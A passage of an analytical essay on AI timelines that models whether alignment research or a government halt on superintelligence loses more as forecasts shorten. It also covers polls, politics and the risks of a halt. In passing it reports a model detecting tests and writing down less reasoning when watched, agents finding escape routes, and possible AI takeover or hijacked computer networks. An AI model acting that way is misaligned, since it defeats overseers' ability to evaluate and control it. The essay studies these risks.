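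Other critics suspect commercial motives. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the second essay, and rose on the day the essay appeared. An index provider was adding the stock that day, so the essay may not explain the rise. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford audits and waiting periods, but that they could keep smaller companies out. It also points to a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had promoted in Congress and that would have overridden some state safety rules. The second essay takes the opposite position, that states should be free to go further. UA.News reports that an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise the draft bill.

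Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. Outsiders can't determine what motivates him, but they would learn more from comparing the essay with the next bill Anthropic supports than from reading either alone.

### Whether short pauses lead to lasting prevention

The pauses of 2026 have done more to prepare for preventing superintelligence than to delay it. OpenAI found and fixed ways its agents could escape. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes their weights harder to steal and so gives prevention efforts more time. Both companies also had to decide which projects to stop and which to continue, and a government ordering a halt would face the same choices.

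None of this obliges a company to stop next time. Amodei calls a full halt infeasible and undesirable, OpenAI's November statement gives government no role in enforcing its thresholds, and the White House accord relies on voluntary promises. Voluntary measures could replace binding ones if politicians accept a few weeks' delay as proof that companies can regulate themselves.

All the leading companies would have to slow down together for at least six months, more than four times as long as Anthropic's delay, to cover the time until a law works. They would need permission to coordinate, and evaluators in place, before a crisis. Amodei's waiting period could become part of such a law, but he names no bill or sponsor for it in his essay. Unless Congress takes up the 14-day rule or rivals adopt it, it will remain an experiment that one company can end at any time.

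## Calculating which strategy loses more when the deadline moves

The estimated lead times for alignment and prevention overlap too much to show which strategy an earlier deadline would hurt more. A simple model with illustrative numbers makes the comparison easier, mainly by showing which assumptions determine the answer.

### A model with two clocks

Suppose each strategy runs on its own clock. The earlier formula for laws and treaties then works for both, with T as the number of years to the deadline:

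chance of success = q × F(T)

Again, q is the chance of success given unlimited time, and F(T) the chance that the lead time is T years or less. If the deadline moves from T₁ years away to T₂, which is sooner, the strategy loses

q × [F(T₁) − F(T₂)]

The model assumes that lead times are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A lognormal lead time is never negative, and it can exceed its median by many years but can fall short of it by only a few. In symbols,

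F(T) = Φ(ln(T ÷ median) ÷ σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution found in any statistics table, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. With σ at 0.5, there is an 80% chance that the lead time is between about half the median and twice the median.

Alignment has a median of 5 years, halfway between the earlier middle estimates of four and six. Its q is 0.6, consistent with Kokotajlo's view, reported in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that alignment is probably solvable with enough time. Prevention has a median of 2 years, slightly less than the middle estimate for a US law. Its q is 0.3, about half the success rate of the eight nuclear, chemical and ozone proposals considered earlier, because a ban on superintelligence would threaten more valuable products.

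With six years left, the chance for alignment is 0.6 × Φ(ln(6 ÷ 5) ÷ 0.5) = 0.6 × Φ(0.365) = 0.6 × 0.642 = 0.385. The same calculation gives the other chances.

| Years to the deadline | Alignment succeeds | Prevention succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 38.5% | 29.6% |
| 3 | 9.2% | 23.7% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 2.5% |

When the deadline moves from six years to three, alignment loses 29 percentage points and prevention loses 6. When it moves from three years to one, alignment loses 9 points and prevention loses 21.

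Cutting the deadline from six years to three lowers alignment's chance of success more than prevention's, because nearly half of alignment's possible lead times fall in that range. Prevention will almost certainly succeed within six years if it ever does, and it would rarely need the last three. Cutting the deadline from three years to one lowers prevention's chance more, because most of its possible lead times fall in that range and alignment already has little chance of success with three years left.

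The strategy whose lead time is near the deadline therefore loses more. A lost month hurts alignment more when the deadline is over about 2.6 years away, and prevention more when it is closer. Alignment is most sensitive at 3.9 years, when it loses 0.9 points per month, and prevention at 1.6 years, when it loses 1.1 points per month.

The reversal disappears if each strategy's loss is measured as a share of its original chance. Alignment then loses more both times, 76% against 20% and over 99% against 90%. When two lognormal lead times have the same spread, the slower strategy always loses the larger share. Percentage points better show how much the overall outlook has worsened, because losing all of a 1% chance doesn't change the outlook much.

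### If prevention is the slower strategy

Swapping the two medians, and leaving q and σ as they were, reverses the order.

| Medians | Deadline moves | Alignment loses | Prevention loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment 5 years, prevention 2 | From 6 years to 3 | 29.3 points | 5.8 points |
| Alignment 5 years, prevention 2 | From 3 years to 1 | 9.2 points | 21.3 points |
| Alignment 2 years, prevention 5 | From 6 years to 3 | 11.7 points | 14.7 points |
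| Alignment 2 years, prevention 5 | From 3 years to 1 | 42.5 points | 4.6 points |

The swapped case is realistic for some readers. Someone who thinks prevention needs a US–China agreement would give prevention a median of perhaps seven years. Someone who thinks alignment only has to produce a first automated researcher that isn't successfully scheming would give alignment a median of less than two. Two people can therefore accept the same forecast and model but disagree about which strategy the forecast hurts more, because they disagree about what each strategy has to achieve.

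### Moving probabilities instead of a date

November's news moved probability from later years to earlier ones, rather than changing a known deadline. The model can account for this by calculating each strategy's chance of success in every band of the earlier worked example and averaging the results. The calculation below represents the four bands with deadlines of six months, two years, four and a half years and ten years, and keeps the alignment deadline six months before SAR.

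With the original medians, alignment's chance of success falls 7 points, from about 26% before METR's assessment to 19% now, and prevention's falls 4 points, from about 22% to 18%. Both losses are much smaller than in the examples with a single date because the deadline could still be many years away, in which case neither strategy has lost anything.

On these numbers, the November revision hurts alignment more, by three points. That difference is small enough that other weights or medians could easily reverse the result.

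### What a halt is worth to alignment

So far the model has treated the strategies as separate, but a halt would also give alignment researchers more time. Let A(T) be alignment's chance with T years left and P(T) the chance of a halt by then. If a halt moves alignment's deadline back by h years, the overall chance that somebody aligns superintelligence in time is

A(T) + P(T) × [A(T + h) − A(T)]

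The part in square brackets is how much a halt would raise alignment's chance of success. With three years left, a five-year halt would raise that chance from 9.2% to 49.6%, a gain of 40 points, so raising the chance of a halt by 10 points adds 4 points to the overall chance of success. With one year left, the halt would raise alignment's chance from almost nothing to 38.5%, so the same increase adds nearly 4 points. With six years left, it would add less than 2, because alignment has a fair chance without a halt.

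The value of making a halt more likely thus hardly changes between three years and one, although the chance of a halt falls from 24% to 2.5%. The overall chance of success falls from 44% with six years left to 19% with three and 1% with one. The halt accounts for about an eighth of that total with six years left, half with three and nearly all of it with one.

Suppose campaigners win enough support to raise prevention's q from 0.3 to 0.4. This adds 3.2 points to overall success if the deadline is three years away, but only 0.3 if it is one year away, because the resulting law would usually come too late. Suppose instead that officials cut prevention's median lead time from two years to eighteen months, perhaps by drafting rules and training inspectors in advance. That adds about 1.5 points at either deadline. Winning support is therefore worth about twice as much as saving six months when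 three years remain, but less than a quarter as much when one year remains.

#### How long the halt lasts

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans partly by how much time they provide for safety work. Strong international cooperation could provide ten years, and the US government could provide one to three. A leading company willing to use up its lead could provide two to nine months. The next table covers that range.

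| Length of halt | Gain with 6 years left | Gain with 3 years left | Gain with 1 year left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.5 points | 5.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 1 year | 6.4 points | 10.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 3 years | 14.3 points | 29.3 points | 19.6 points |
| 5 years | 18.0 points | 40.4 points | 38.5 points |
| 10 years | 20.9 points | 49.1 points | 56.5 points |

The claim that a halt is worth about the same with three years left as with one holds only for halts of about five years. A six-month halt is worth ten times as much with three years left as with one, because alignment is unlikely to be solved in eighteen months if the median time needed is five years. A ten-year halt is worth more with one year left, because it raises the chance of solving alignment in time from very low to good.

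#### What researchers can do during it

Every year of halt counts equally in the table, but *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls the length of a slowdown an imperfect measure of how much it reduces risk, and puts more weight on how much safety work gets done and how much AI helps with it. If AI tripled the speed of all alignment research during a one-year halt, that year would count as three in the table, and with three years left the gain would rise from 10.5 points to 29.3.

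AI could help alignment research a great deal if the halt started late. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), AI systems in guarded data centres do tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work during the plan's pause. The guards matter because nobody would yet know whether these AIs were aligned.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also expects a late pause to be more productive than an early one. He thinks that once developers have a system capable of AGI, safety researchers could make very rapid progress for some weeks or months by studying it, and fast progress for about another year. Their pace would then return to roughly what it was before for several years, and slow further as only fundamental problems remained. If he is right, the first year of a late halt is worth more than the table suggests and the tenth is worth less.

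### How far the result depends on the chosen numbers

The result depends most on the spread of lead times. A σ of 0.5 gives alignment an 80% chance of needing between 2.6 and 9.5 years, which is much narrower than the range of expert opinion. If σ is 1 for both strategies, alignment loses 15 points and prevention loses 12 when the deadline moves from three years to one. Alignment then loses more in both moves, so the reversal disappears. If σ is 1 only for alignment, where experts disagree more, alignment loses 15 points and prevention loses 21, so the reversal returns.

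The reversal also happens only if both strategies have a real chance of success. If prevention's q is below about 13%, alignment loses more in both moves because prevention had too little to lose. Someone who thinks governments will never stop AI is in this position, and would worry about alignment whichever way the deadline moved. If alignment's q is below about 12%, prevention loses more in both moves. MIRI's view of alignment over the coming decades is close to this case.

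Giving the strategies separate deadlines changes little. If alignment's deadline is always six months before prevention's, alignment loses 30 points in the first move and 5 in the second, while prevention still loses 6 and 21.

#### Clocks that influence each other

The value of a halt depends on whether the two lead times are related, although the separate losses don't. With three years left, alignment researchers finish in time without a halt in 9% of the model's futures. In 50%, they need more than the extra five years a halt would provide, or never succeed. A halt makes a difference only in the 40% where those five years would let them finish.

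If halts are equally likely in every future, an extra 10% chance of one adds 4 points. If governments could somehow halt AI only in the futures where five more years are enough, that extra 10% would add all 10 points. But governments may stop AI mainly because researchers tell them that alignment is going terribly. Halts would then happen mostly in futures where even five more years aren't enough, and the extra 10% could add almost nothing.

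#### Lead times that respond to alarm

The model keeps lead times fixed when the deadline moves, but a frightening forecast could make people act faster. If the news that moves the deadline from three years to one also halves prevention's median lead time, from two years to one, prevention's chance of success is 15% instead of 2.5%. It then loses 9 percentage points, about the same as alignment. Politics could plausibly speed up that much, since most of the delay in past treaties was political, but fear does less to speed up experiments and conceptual work.

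#### Work already done

Lead times in the model start now, so anyone who takes them from past cases has to subtract the work people have already finished. Progress so far is also evidence of how difficult the problem is. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* suggests assigning probabilities to a range of possible difficulties, ruling out those that would already have led to success, and scaling up the remaining probabilities so that they again add up to 100%.

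Suppose the deadline is three years away and two of them pass without a halt. Prevention's chance of succeeding in the final year is then

(23.7% − 15%) ÷ (100% − 15%) = 10%

where 15% is the chance that it would have succeeded within two years. That is four times the 2.5% chance of a campaign that starts with one year left. The failure so far is also bad news, because it lowers the chance that prevention would ever work from 30% to about 18%.

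A deadline that is close because time has passed is therefore less damaging than one that is close because forecasters have changed their minds. People have already used the years that passed, but a revised forecast removes years they were still planning to use.

#### AI that speeds up only one of them

If the deadline moves from six years to three because AI has doubled the speed of all research, alignment's median time also halves, from five years to two and a half, so its chance of success stays at 38.5%. Prevention, which depends on politicians, still loses 6 percentage points. In this case the shorter deadline would hurt prevention more, the opposite of the first result.

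But if AI can't speed up one of the five years of work, the median falls only to three years and alignment loses 8.5 points, which is again more than prevention loses.

AI could also speed up prevention efforts. *Introducing Plan A* expresses the hope that trustworthy AI forecasters will advise voters and politicians, and so create political will that doesn't exist today. It is hard to imagine such forecasters becoming available and trusted in time if the deadline is one year away.

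### Halts that end badly

The formula for overall success assumes that a halt never makes things worse. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a broken agreement could leave the world worse off than no agreement. If chips and know-how accumulate during the halt, a project that secretly breaks the agreement might reach superintelligence within a week. Each side would know this and be tempted to break the agreement first.

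Let b be the chance that a halt ends so badly that alignment loses any prospect of success. A five-year halt then helps only if

(1 − b) × A(T + 5) > A(T)

With six years left, a halt stops being worthwhile once b, the risk that it ends badly, exceeds 32%. The limit is 81% with three years left and over 99% with one year left. It rises as the deadline gets closer because a halt that ends badly then has less to ruin.

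This fits Forethought's reasoning that the harm from a failed deal depends on how dangerous the world would have been without it. In its first example, superintelligence is already 99% likely to cause extinction, so a faster race could hardly make the danger worse. In its second, the danger is 10% and progress would have stayed gradual because companies lacked computing power, so a failed halt could do great harm. If a successful halt cut the danger from 10% to 5%, even a 6% chance of disaster from the halt itself would outweigh that benefit. Much of the disagreement about halts may be disagreement about the starting level of danger.

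A commenter in the discussion *Plan A by AI 2040* doubts that speed is the main cause of risk and expects knowledge about alignment to matter too. That knowledge would survive the end of an agreement. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a halt began just before a three-year deadline and collapsed after two years, researchers would have had five years in total, and the chance of alignment succeeding would have risen from 9% to 30%, even if superintelligence followed at once. For the halt to do net harm, its collapse would have to make even well-understood methods useless, for example because panicked developers skipped them.

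Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, seem pointless, and make people less willing to pause when it matters. It might exempt the military and push AI development there, require a control apparatus that outlives its purpose, or never end. In the model, a failed early pause would lower q for any later attempt, which is a reason to count it as a loss for prevention as well as for alignment.

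#### The cost of waiting

A halt that goes well has costs too, because superintelligence might cure diseases that people will otherwise die of. Bostrom estimates how long a delay is worthwhile if the only aim is to give people alive today as many years of life as possible. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with an aligned one. The best delay is

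(1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the chance of catastrophe if someone launches superintelligence now, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a delay of about nine years. If it halves each year instead, the delay is four years. If it falls by only 1% a year, the best delay is zero, because people would die of other causes faster than the launch became safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is only eight months.

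These figures exclude people not yet born. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay lowers the risk of extinction. Even if only people alive today count, the best delay is much longer than a five-year halt for someone who puts the present risk at 50% and expects steady progress in safety.

### When extra work counts most

Extra work may help most on a strategy other than the one that has lost the most. Two older papers by researchers at or connected to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute partly conflict on where extra work helps most.

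In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that an hour's work can be worth ten times more or less depending on when someone does it. Distant problems are hard to see clearly, so specific research done early may address the wrong risk or duplicate what others would have done anyway. Early work is more valuable if it corrects the general direction, improves people's skills or brings in more workers. Ord also gave "serial depth", the need to do some work in sequence, as a reason to start early, but he was least certain about it. His examples from business suggested that it requires a head start of a couple of years at most.

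Ord therefore advised spending the following decade building a movement and choosing a direction, and leaving most technical work until later. This advice depended on a median forecast of 2040 to 2050 for human-level AI. He thought an hour spent on recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. If a movement grows by 30% a year, that return takes more than 17 years, and after three years the hour has produced only about two. With a deadline that close, most of his reasons for postponing direct work no longer apply. His case for general resources such as political influence still partly holds, because people can use influence for whatever turns out to matter.

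Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, reached a more urgent conclusion when human-level AI still seemed decades away. He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"). The value of a little extra work on the first, relative to the second, is

(p_soon ÷ p_later) × (n_soon ÷ n_later) × (r_later ÷ r_soon)

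Here p is the probability of each case, n is how well today's work fits the problem people will face, and r is the total work people will have done by the time they need an answer. The r term is inverted because returns diminish, so extra work counts for more in the case where less will have been done.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so extra work on the soon case was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later case, even though the soon case was less likely. Under a second model, in which today's work attracts more work later, the later case came out ahead by about half. Individual estimates varied so much that the product for the first model ranges from 0.1, using all the lowest answers, to 153, using all the highest.

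He warned that the result depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns, where each doubling of effort adds the same chance of success. The Global Priorities Project article justifies this assumption for problems whose difficulty people can't guess even to the nearest factor of ten. It makes an exception for problems that require a known minimum amount of work, because effort below the minimum achieves nothing.

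That exception applies to short deadlines. If extra people made alignment research 10% faster, logarithmic returns would add the same number of points at any deadline. In the two-clock model, the speedup adds 4 points with six years left, 3 with three years left and 0.04 with one. Cotton-Barratt's case for giving early deadlines extra attention therefore holds only while there is time for the slowest necessary steps. If alignment takes a median of five years, a one-year deadline is too close, and extra work aimed at it would do more good by speeding up a halt or by pursuing the nearer goal of a trustworthy first automated researcher.

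## Judging whether prevention becomes more urgent or infeasible

People who accept the same short timeline disagree about whether to try to prevent superintelligence. Some conclude that governments must halt AI development before working on alignment. Others conclude that nobody can arrange a halt in the time left, so people who worry about superintelligence should help the leading companies build it safely. Each argument has several premises, and a reader may accept only some of them.

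### The argument that prevention is more urgent

1. AI could take over AI research soon, perhaps in 2027, and superintelligence could follow quickly.
2. Alignment research won't be ready by then.
3. If developers rely on misaligned systems anyway, people could permanently lose control.
4. Only a halt or a sharp slowdown would give alignment research the time it needs.

The conclusion is that a halt has to come first.

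Lifland and colleagues argued this on 10 November. They expect SAR in 2027 and see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They think everyone would be in an extremely bad position if a company let a misaligned SAR design its own successors.

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion but expects the danger to be spread over a longer period. According to Mowshowitz's account of a podcast interview with Christiano, he sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If developers also take no serious precautions, he puts the chance of losing control in that year at well over 10%. In his lectures, Christiano said that the risk of a takeover within three years is high and that much of it lies beyond the first year. He called the available fixes for misbehaving models promising but partial.

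MIRI's argument for prevention depends least on timelines. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025, a year before METR's assessment, that AI would probably cross the threshold for runaway progress before anyone had solved the core of alignment. On that view, the November news left less time to negotiate a treaty but hardly changed the case for one. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) had already urged supporters in June to ask their political representatives to back an international halt. MIRI saw an opening because Anthropic had just said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

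Mowshowitz agrees that alignment needs more time, but he also warns against any plan that fails if the crucial events come later than 2027. A campaign for a halt avoids this problem only if its supporters don't rely entirely on that date.

The second and fourth premises are the easiest to dispute. Someone who thinks alignment only has to prevent the first automated researchers from scheming successfully may expect it to be ready in time. Extra time also helps only if researchers use it well. If all four premises are true, a halt would be valuable, but it may still be infeasible.

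A person can also want a pause without accepting any of them. Casper supports a pause because he fears the power of a few companies. METR's findings therefore gave him little reason to want it more urgently, unless faster progress also concentrates power faster.

### The argument that prevention is infeasible

1. Governments can't pass and enforce a halt before the deadline.
2. Rival companies and countries won't agree to one.
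3. A halt that fails, or that binds only some developers, hands the lead to less careful ones.
4. People inside the leading companies can still make the systems safer.

The conclusion is that effort belongs inside the companies.

Amodei accepts much of this, although he also wants laws that slow development. In his second essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they could not.

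Amodei's argument for working inside a company rests on what he calls the Race to the Top. When one of Anthropic's safety practices attracts new hires, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This works best for a company in the lead, and he admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that rivals copy the leader's pursuit of superintelligence along with its safety practices, and that this trade-off isn't worth making if even the best practices are inadequate.

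Only Amodei's first reason is about feasibility. The other two would count against a halt even if every country joined it. He has a personal reason to care about AI's benefits, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In his first essay, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so during a ten-year halt many people could die of diseases that AI would have cured. Rodriguez (2026) partly answers this in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, arguing that people could keep using today's models during a halt and have barely begun to apply them to science and medicine.

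Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties, a question the blogger Scott Alexander has asked. If Amodei said yes, the dispute would be about diplomacy and verification. If he said no, as Mowshowitz expects, it would be about the benefits of AI and the difficulty of alignment.

Amodei's case depends most on the belief that companies can build AI safely, which is also the belief with the least support. A company can keep a promise to stop only if it notices the danger. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra detected around half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Anthropic might have decided differently, but it faces the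 same problem with tests.

### Whether rivals would agree, and what happens if they don't

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have not agreed to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". China dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

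China's response is weaker evidence against a treaty than it looks, because nobody has yet formally offered Beijing a halt that binds both countries equally. Amodei's plan combined talks with continued limits on chip exports to China, and he insisted that China must not overtake the US. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) cites the November 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions as proof that the two rivals can act on a shared danger. But a halt would require both countries to give up a great deal, while that agreement took away nothing either of them wanted.

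A halt also needs more than two parties to agree. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic itself as saying in June that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to agree. Anthropic offered little detail on how to achieve this. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company loosely modeled the idea on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles.

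#### Companies

Commercial rivals find it hard to hold back even when they agree about the danger. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares them with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. In 2025, OpenAI added to its own rules that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

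Rodriguez argues that as timelines shorten, automated research will give a company even less reason to pause alone. If OpenAI pauses for a month today, its rivals gain about a month. If a rival's AI were doing research at three times today's pace, that rival would gain about three months from the same pause. Rodriguez concludes that someone has to set rules for all the companies at once, so she uses the race as an argument for prevention. People who think no government will set such rules see the race as a reason to keep competing.

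#### Countries

The strongest claim in the infeasibility argument is that China would win if the US halted alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, disputes this. It puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from new American models and algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that catching up would take only six months. If China came close to dominance, the US could speed up again.

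The AI Futures Project gives rough numbers, only as an example, for how much regulation might reduce the risk. If development continues at full speed, the period between automated coding and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything might carry a 75% chance of takeover. Strict American regulation might cut that to about 40% while keeping the US ahead. If these figures are anywhere near right, a country can reduce the danger a lot without a treaty.

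Weak security also weakens the case for racing, because a country gains very little from racing ahead if its best model is then stolen. Mowshowitz thinks people should worry more about theft and far less about China catching up by its own efforts. The Korea Times estimates that the US has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, which supports his second point.

The third premise is therefore doubtful for an American halt of several months, if the US improves its security during it. The premise is much stronger for a halt of several years, which China would have time to exploit. Holliday told Nautilus that an American pause might encourage China to take an interest in pausing too, but the ten-year plan he helped write assumes that both countries want to stop.

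### People who reject the premise of near superintelligence

Some people reject the first premise of the urgency argument. They gained new support when OpenAI examined its own progress on a measure similar to METR's and found only a small acceleration, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI's data were richer than what METR could publish about Anthropic. People who doubt there will be a runaway intelligence explosion also note that recent gains came with huge increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue. Christiano disagrees, saying in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) that there is no evidence that progress will slow within four years.

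The sceptics' view undermines both arguments. If superintelligence is fifteen years away, a halt is less urgent because alignment research may be ready without one. But governments would also have more time to negotiate a halt. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, took just over thirteen years from proposal to enforcement.

### Why both conclusions can be true

The urgency and infeasibility arguments can both be correct, because a shorter timeline can increase how much good a halt would do while reducing how much a given amount of effort would raise the chance of one.

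Some of the strongest advocates of a halt accept that it is currently infeasible. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. Holliday says political will is possibly the hardest part of his group's plan. According to Axios, the AI Futures Project thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it forever.

Carrying out a slowdown is a smaller obstacle, at least inside the US. The AI Futures Project believes that the government could order American companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. It could require them to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. Some versions might need Congress to act, but the quickest ones mainly depend on the president being willing to order them.

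In June 2026 the US government banned Anthropic's Claude Fable, an AI model, apparently through export controls. Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, welcomed the ban as a precedent, even though he thought officials had bad motives and carried it out "like a clown show". Prakash Narayanan, a host of the livestream on which Shapira was speaking, objected that such improvised action looks selective and vengeful, and leads people in the industry to distrust the government. Both could be right. The ban shows that officials can act against one product at short notice, but it is much weaker evidence that they could stop every company's research.

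It is therefore fair to call a working US–China treaty within a year infeasible. An American slowdown is infeasible only in the sense that the people in power don't want one, so whether prevention deserves more effort depends largely on how easily that could change.

### Whether shorter timelines raise political will

Polls show broad support for slowing AI, but they don't show that it has grown. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported in 2023 that 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Three years later, 64% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The questions differ, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that concern has fallen. But the large majority who wanted a slowdown in 2023 still had no binding federal law three years later.

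Support for stopping, as opposed to slowing, depends on the question:

- Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a September poll by Data for Progress on pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence. It found 68% in favour and 25% against, with 63% of Republicans in favour.
- Public First's September poll for Politico asked people in six countries whether AI was now advanced enough and its development should pause. Between 45% and 51% agreed, and 31% to 40% wanted development to continue. Trump's voters were almost evenly split, with 44% for a pause and 40% against.
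- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted it to slow down, and most also wanted the US to develop it faster than China.

The last two wishes conflict unless China slows down too, so a politician could cite the same poll to support either a treaty or a race. In Public First's poll, nearly half of Trump's voters said the US shouldn't give up its lead, even if keeping it meant taking risks. Republican support for a pause may therefore shrink once opponents mention China, which matters because overriding a Trump veto would require many Republican votes.

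Many people who want action on AI also have harms other than superintelligence in mind. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of Americans see a high risk of human extinction, while 65% see a high risk of heavy job losses and 73% see a high risk of AI hacking secure systems. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten want the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many want it to protect workers. Congress could satisfy much of this demand by helping workers and limiting data centres, without regulating frontier research.

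The November elections support the same conclusion. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important reason for the swing against the Republicans. That is enough to get politicians' attention, but it isn't a mandate for a halt, and neither chamber has voted on a halt.

#### Incidents seem to matter more than forecasts

Until recently, advocates of regulation had little concrete evidence to show politicians. Amodei wrote in June that policymakers were hard to persuade while AI's radical effects were still invisible, and that good policies were hard to design in advance. Wiblin says two events did more than anything else to build support in Congress: the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could kill everyone. Both happened before METR's assessment, and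 neither was a forecast.

Wiblin expects that changing Trump's mind, or winning enough votes to override him, would take another event at least as shocking. Such an event may come soon. According to The Indian Express, Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months misaligned AI agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, shorter timelines could indirectly raise political will, because more capable systems cause more alarming accidents. Relying on this is dangerous because the accident that convinces Congress might also be irreversible. Christiano adds that shutting AI down requires many people to agree, and that capable AI systems could disrupt their coordination.

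Some action may be possible without another shock. Wiblin thinks a few measures could already win 70 to 90 votes in the Senate, where overriding a veto takes 67. One would require companies to secure their model weights before training more powerful models. This would work as a conditional pause, but senators who oppose slowing AI could still vote for it as a defence against Chinese spying. His estimate is a guess, but a Senate vote on such a bill would test it.

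#### What could reduce political will

A false alarm could make the next warning less persuasive. In March 2023, more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, didn't sign. Amodei now says the models then were too weak to act coherently or to deceive people much. Critics such as the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that the letter ignored existing harms, and people who warned of extinction came to be called "AI doomers".

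The letter didn't destroy public support, since the 72% poll came later that year. But the letter gave no single date for a disaster. If 2027 ends without anything like SAR, opponents will be able to quote forecasts that named the year, and Trump already calls the warnings a "hoax". Forecasters can limit the damage by stating probabilities, as most of them do, though headlines usually leave the probabilities out.

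The pressure to race could also grow. A president who hears that superintelligence may be a year away could decide to stop it or to get it first, and Trump's public statements lean towards getting it first. The same forecast could therefore increase public support for a halt while reducing support in the White House.

On the evidence so far, political will has risen since the summer among legislators and company leaders, but hardly at all among the few people who could order a halt. It changed within weeks of visible events, much faster than alignment research progresses. This makes it hard to argue that prevention is permanently infeasible, but it doesn't make success likely in any particular year.

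### What a hasty or failed halt could cost

#### Bad law

A law that Congress writes in the weeks after a disaster may be poor. Wiblin expects that most legislators who join the debate then will know little about AI, and that a furious public may want them to punish AI companies even if that makes no one safer. He predicts that the public's demand will shrink to a slogan such as "ban superintelligence". He recommends drafting good legislation now, while people have time to think, so that it is ready when support arrives.

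Drafters then have to choose between crude rules and rules that officials can abuse. The AI Futures Project would ideally have independent assessors estimate the risk from each company and require that risk to stay below a limit, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. This would reward companies for real safety measures. But the estimates depend on judgement, so a government could use the system against a company it disliked, and companies would lobby the assessors.

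Fixed shares of computing power are harder to manipulate. One version would reserve 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. But this approach provides most of its extra time early, when AI is still fairly weak, and less later, when each month matters more.

#### Concentrated power

A government strong enough to stop every frontier project could also keep the best models for itself. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects states to take control of frontier AI as they once did with armies and missiles. He accepts that the security risks are real, but fears that hurried measures will give control of the technology to intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees, who could then entrench themselves. He wants security measures that spread some of the power.

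The problem remains if companies set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei is proposing rules for a race his own company is winning, and asks why the industry should police itself. An effective halt at least reduces what anyone can do with the next generation of models. But it doesn't settle who controls current models, so a law imposing a halt would also need to limit the government's use of AI during the halt.

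#### Spare computing capacity

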